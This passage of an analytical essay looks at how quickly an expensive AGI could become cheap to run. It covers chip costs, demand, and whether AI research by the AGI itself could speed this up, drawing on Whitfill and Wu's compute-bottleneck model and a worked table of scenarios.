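Epoch AI also questioned the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. In another study, one RL algorithm improved scores more than twice as fast as another for the same relative increase in compute, though at a much smaller scale. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL while it was a tiny part of training costs.

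We think Ord's argument is a good reason to expect a large c, but not a good reason to expect a small f. The models he considered were the best available when they came out, so their running costs show what a new ability costs at first. Epoch AI's figures show that this cost has so far fallen quickly afterwards, including for reasoning models.

### What could slow the fall

Some of the past savings can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI expects that below some number of parameters, a model is too small to be a good general agent, however well its developer distils it. Profit margins also can't stay below zero for long. On the AIME, the price of reaching a given score fell 2.5 times as fast for all models as for open-weight ones, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to growing competition. If only one company had an AGI, it would not face that competition and could keep its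 price high even as its costs fell.

Chip prices could also stop falling. AI chips need a lot of fast memory, which was scarce in 2026. Best Practice AI's *AI Intelligence Brief* (2026) reported in June that Samsung and SK Hynix were preparing very large investments in response, and that Apple had raised MacBook and iPad prices by 20%.

However, a chip shortage would lengthen the delay only modestly. If it permanently doubled the rent of AI chips, an AGI would become competitive only six months later at f = 4. If chips never became cheaper again but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a thousandfold gap would take 6.3 years to close instead of about five. Chip rents would have to quadruple every year to cancel the whole fall in running cost at f = 4.

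Demand is rising fast. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. But supply is growing too. The computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters. Another Epoch AI analysis, published in August, concluded that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth.

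Genewein and colleagues note that much of the new computing capacity could go to AI research or to large simulations that generate training data, rather than to serving customers. Prices would then fall more slowly than the cost of the underlying computation.

### Could a costly AGI make itself cheaper?

The trends so far come from years when people did most of the research. An AGI could work on making itself more efficient, and people disagree about how much this would help.

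One participant in the online discussion of AGI numbers accepted that the very first AGI might be a collection of inefficient tricks that used enormous amounts of inference compute, but expected this to last only hours or days. They argued that a system that needed far more computation than a human brain would surely have many easy savings left and be clever enough to find them. Another participant replied that such a system would be like one more Einstein. It might make existing laboratories 1.2 times as productive, and the gains would compound slowly. The first participant answered that researchers can test some kinds of improvement very quickly, so progress would take days rather than years. The second was unconvinced, because Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, could already make the same kinds of improvement, and his work had not caused such jumps.

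If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, as is usual, they take 6.3 years to become 1,000 times more efficient. If research went 1.2 times as fast, this would take 5.2 years. Research would have to go about 230 times as fast for it to take ten days.

The brain runs on 20 watts, while an AGI that occupied 2,100 H100s would draw about 2 million watts. This suggests that large savings are possible, but it doesn't show how hard they are to find.

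### Can thinking replace experiments?

Even a brilliant researcher has to test ideas, and in AI research this takes computing power. If extra thinking can't make up for a lack of experiments, an AGI that became cheaper and more numerous would soon run short of chips to test its ideas on. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turned this question into a model that they could compare with data. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

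dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the compute available for research, and L is the number of researchers, human or artificial. θ is a constant. A value of φ below 1 means that each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. λ is at most 1 and allows for the fact that many researchers working at once duplicate some of each other's work. F combines the two inputs into one measure of research effort:

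F(K, L) = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Economists call this a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. γ is the weight of compute, and the elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0 they are useful only in a fixed proportion, like taxis and drivers. At σ = 1/2 with equal weights, the formula simplifies to F = 2 / (1/K + 1/L). If K stays at 1, F can never exceed 2, however many researchers there are. When σ is above 1, F has no such ceiling, and enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. (At exactly 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which has no ceiling either.)

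Whitfill and Wu add an AI that can fully replace a human researcher. The number of copies is A times the inference compute, divided by the compute one copy needs. Better algorithms therefore allow more copies, which then improve the algorithms further. They call it an intelligence explosion if the growth of A keeps accelerating while the number of chips stays the same.

If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ > 1. For φ below 1, this means that r = λ/(1 − φ) is above 1. Here r is the number of times that algorithmic efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. At r = 1.5, doubling the number of researchers would eventually make algorithms 2.8 times as efficient, so the same chips could run 2.8 times as many copies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research,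 but cautions that the data are limited and the models are highly simplified.

If σ is below 1, an explosion requires φ > 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find. But then a constant number of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion without any AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, so a low σ would probably rule out a software-only explosion.

None of these conditions includes the compute needed per copy, so in this model a high running cost delays an explosion but can't prevent one.

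### An estimate that reverses

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee. Each 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute was associated with about 2.6% more compute per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. By this estimate, compute would not be a bottleneck.

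They then counted experiments instead of computation. As models grow, a realistic test of a new idea takes more compute. If a company's research compute and its largest training run both grow tenfold, it can still run only the same number of full-size experiments. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

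Neither estimate is solid. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This makes the number of full-size experiments constant in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate of σ dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They call the results of such checks qualitatively similar, but in their model a value below 1 means that compute is a bottleneck.

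For a summary of the wider debate, Whitfill and Wu refer readers to a post by Davidson, whose estimate of the number of GPT-4 copies we used earlier. The case against a bottleneck, as Whitfill and Wu describe it, is that researchers with more time to think can design and choose their experiments better and learn more from small ones. If results from models a thousandth of the full size were reliable, the same chips could run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. A fixed advantage like this would not change the conditions for an explosion, but an AI that kept getting better at learning from small experiments could keep raising the number of useful experiments.

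### What this means for an AGI that starts out expensive

We can run the model for an AGI that has to become 1,000 times cheaper. We assume the number of chips is fixed and 10,000 human researchers, without help from AGI, make algorithms three times more efficient each year. We also assume that compute and researchers have equal weight, ideas do not get harder to find, and researchers never duplicate each other's work (φ = λ = 1). The last two assumptions favour rapid progress.

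| AI researchers at the start | Years to become 1,000 times cheaper, σ = 0.5 | Years, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 150 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 15,000 | 3.4 | 0.9 |

If the AGI is so expensive that only 150 copies can work on research, the value of σ hardly matters. The copies add 1.5% to the workforce, and people have to do most of the work until the AGI is much cheaper. In that case, the participant who expected one more Einstein is roughly right. With 15,000 copies at the start, the value of σ changes the result by two and a half years. At σ = 0, the AI researchers would not help at all, and every entry would be 6.3 years.

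The other participant's timescale of "days" applies only at the end of the fastest case, where the last tenfold reduction in cost takes about a week. If thinking can replace experiments, an AGI that was already fairly cheap to run could suddenly become much cheaper. An extremely expensive one would first need several years of ordinary progress.

This calculation leaves out limits described in recent work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, experimental compute, inference compute and training compute as possible bottlenecks, so relieving one may leave progress limited by another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes improvements that let AI do more research with the same compute from those that reduce the share of tasks only people can do. An AGI of median ability might still leave the hardest tenth of the research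 to people. Even if it did the other nine tenths instantly and for free, research would go at most ten times as fast.

There is no sign yet of runaway improvement. Epoch AI concluded in October 2026 that AI could not yet automate AI R&D. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* judges that the productivity gains from automation are still too small to cause an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching the level needed. It describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed.

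An AGI that is expensive to run would also be expensive to experiment on. Its developer would have to run it on realistic tasks to find out whether a change had made it cheaper without making it worse. Gundlach and colleagues warn that expensive evaluations slow down research. A test with 1,000 one-hour tasks would cost $5.2 million at $5,200 an hour, compared with $500 at 50 cents an hour.
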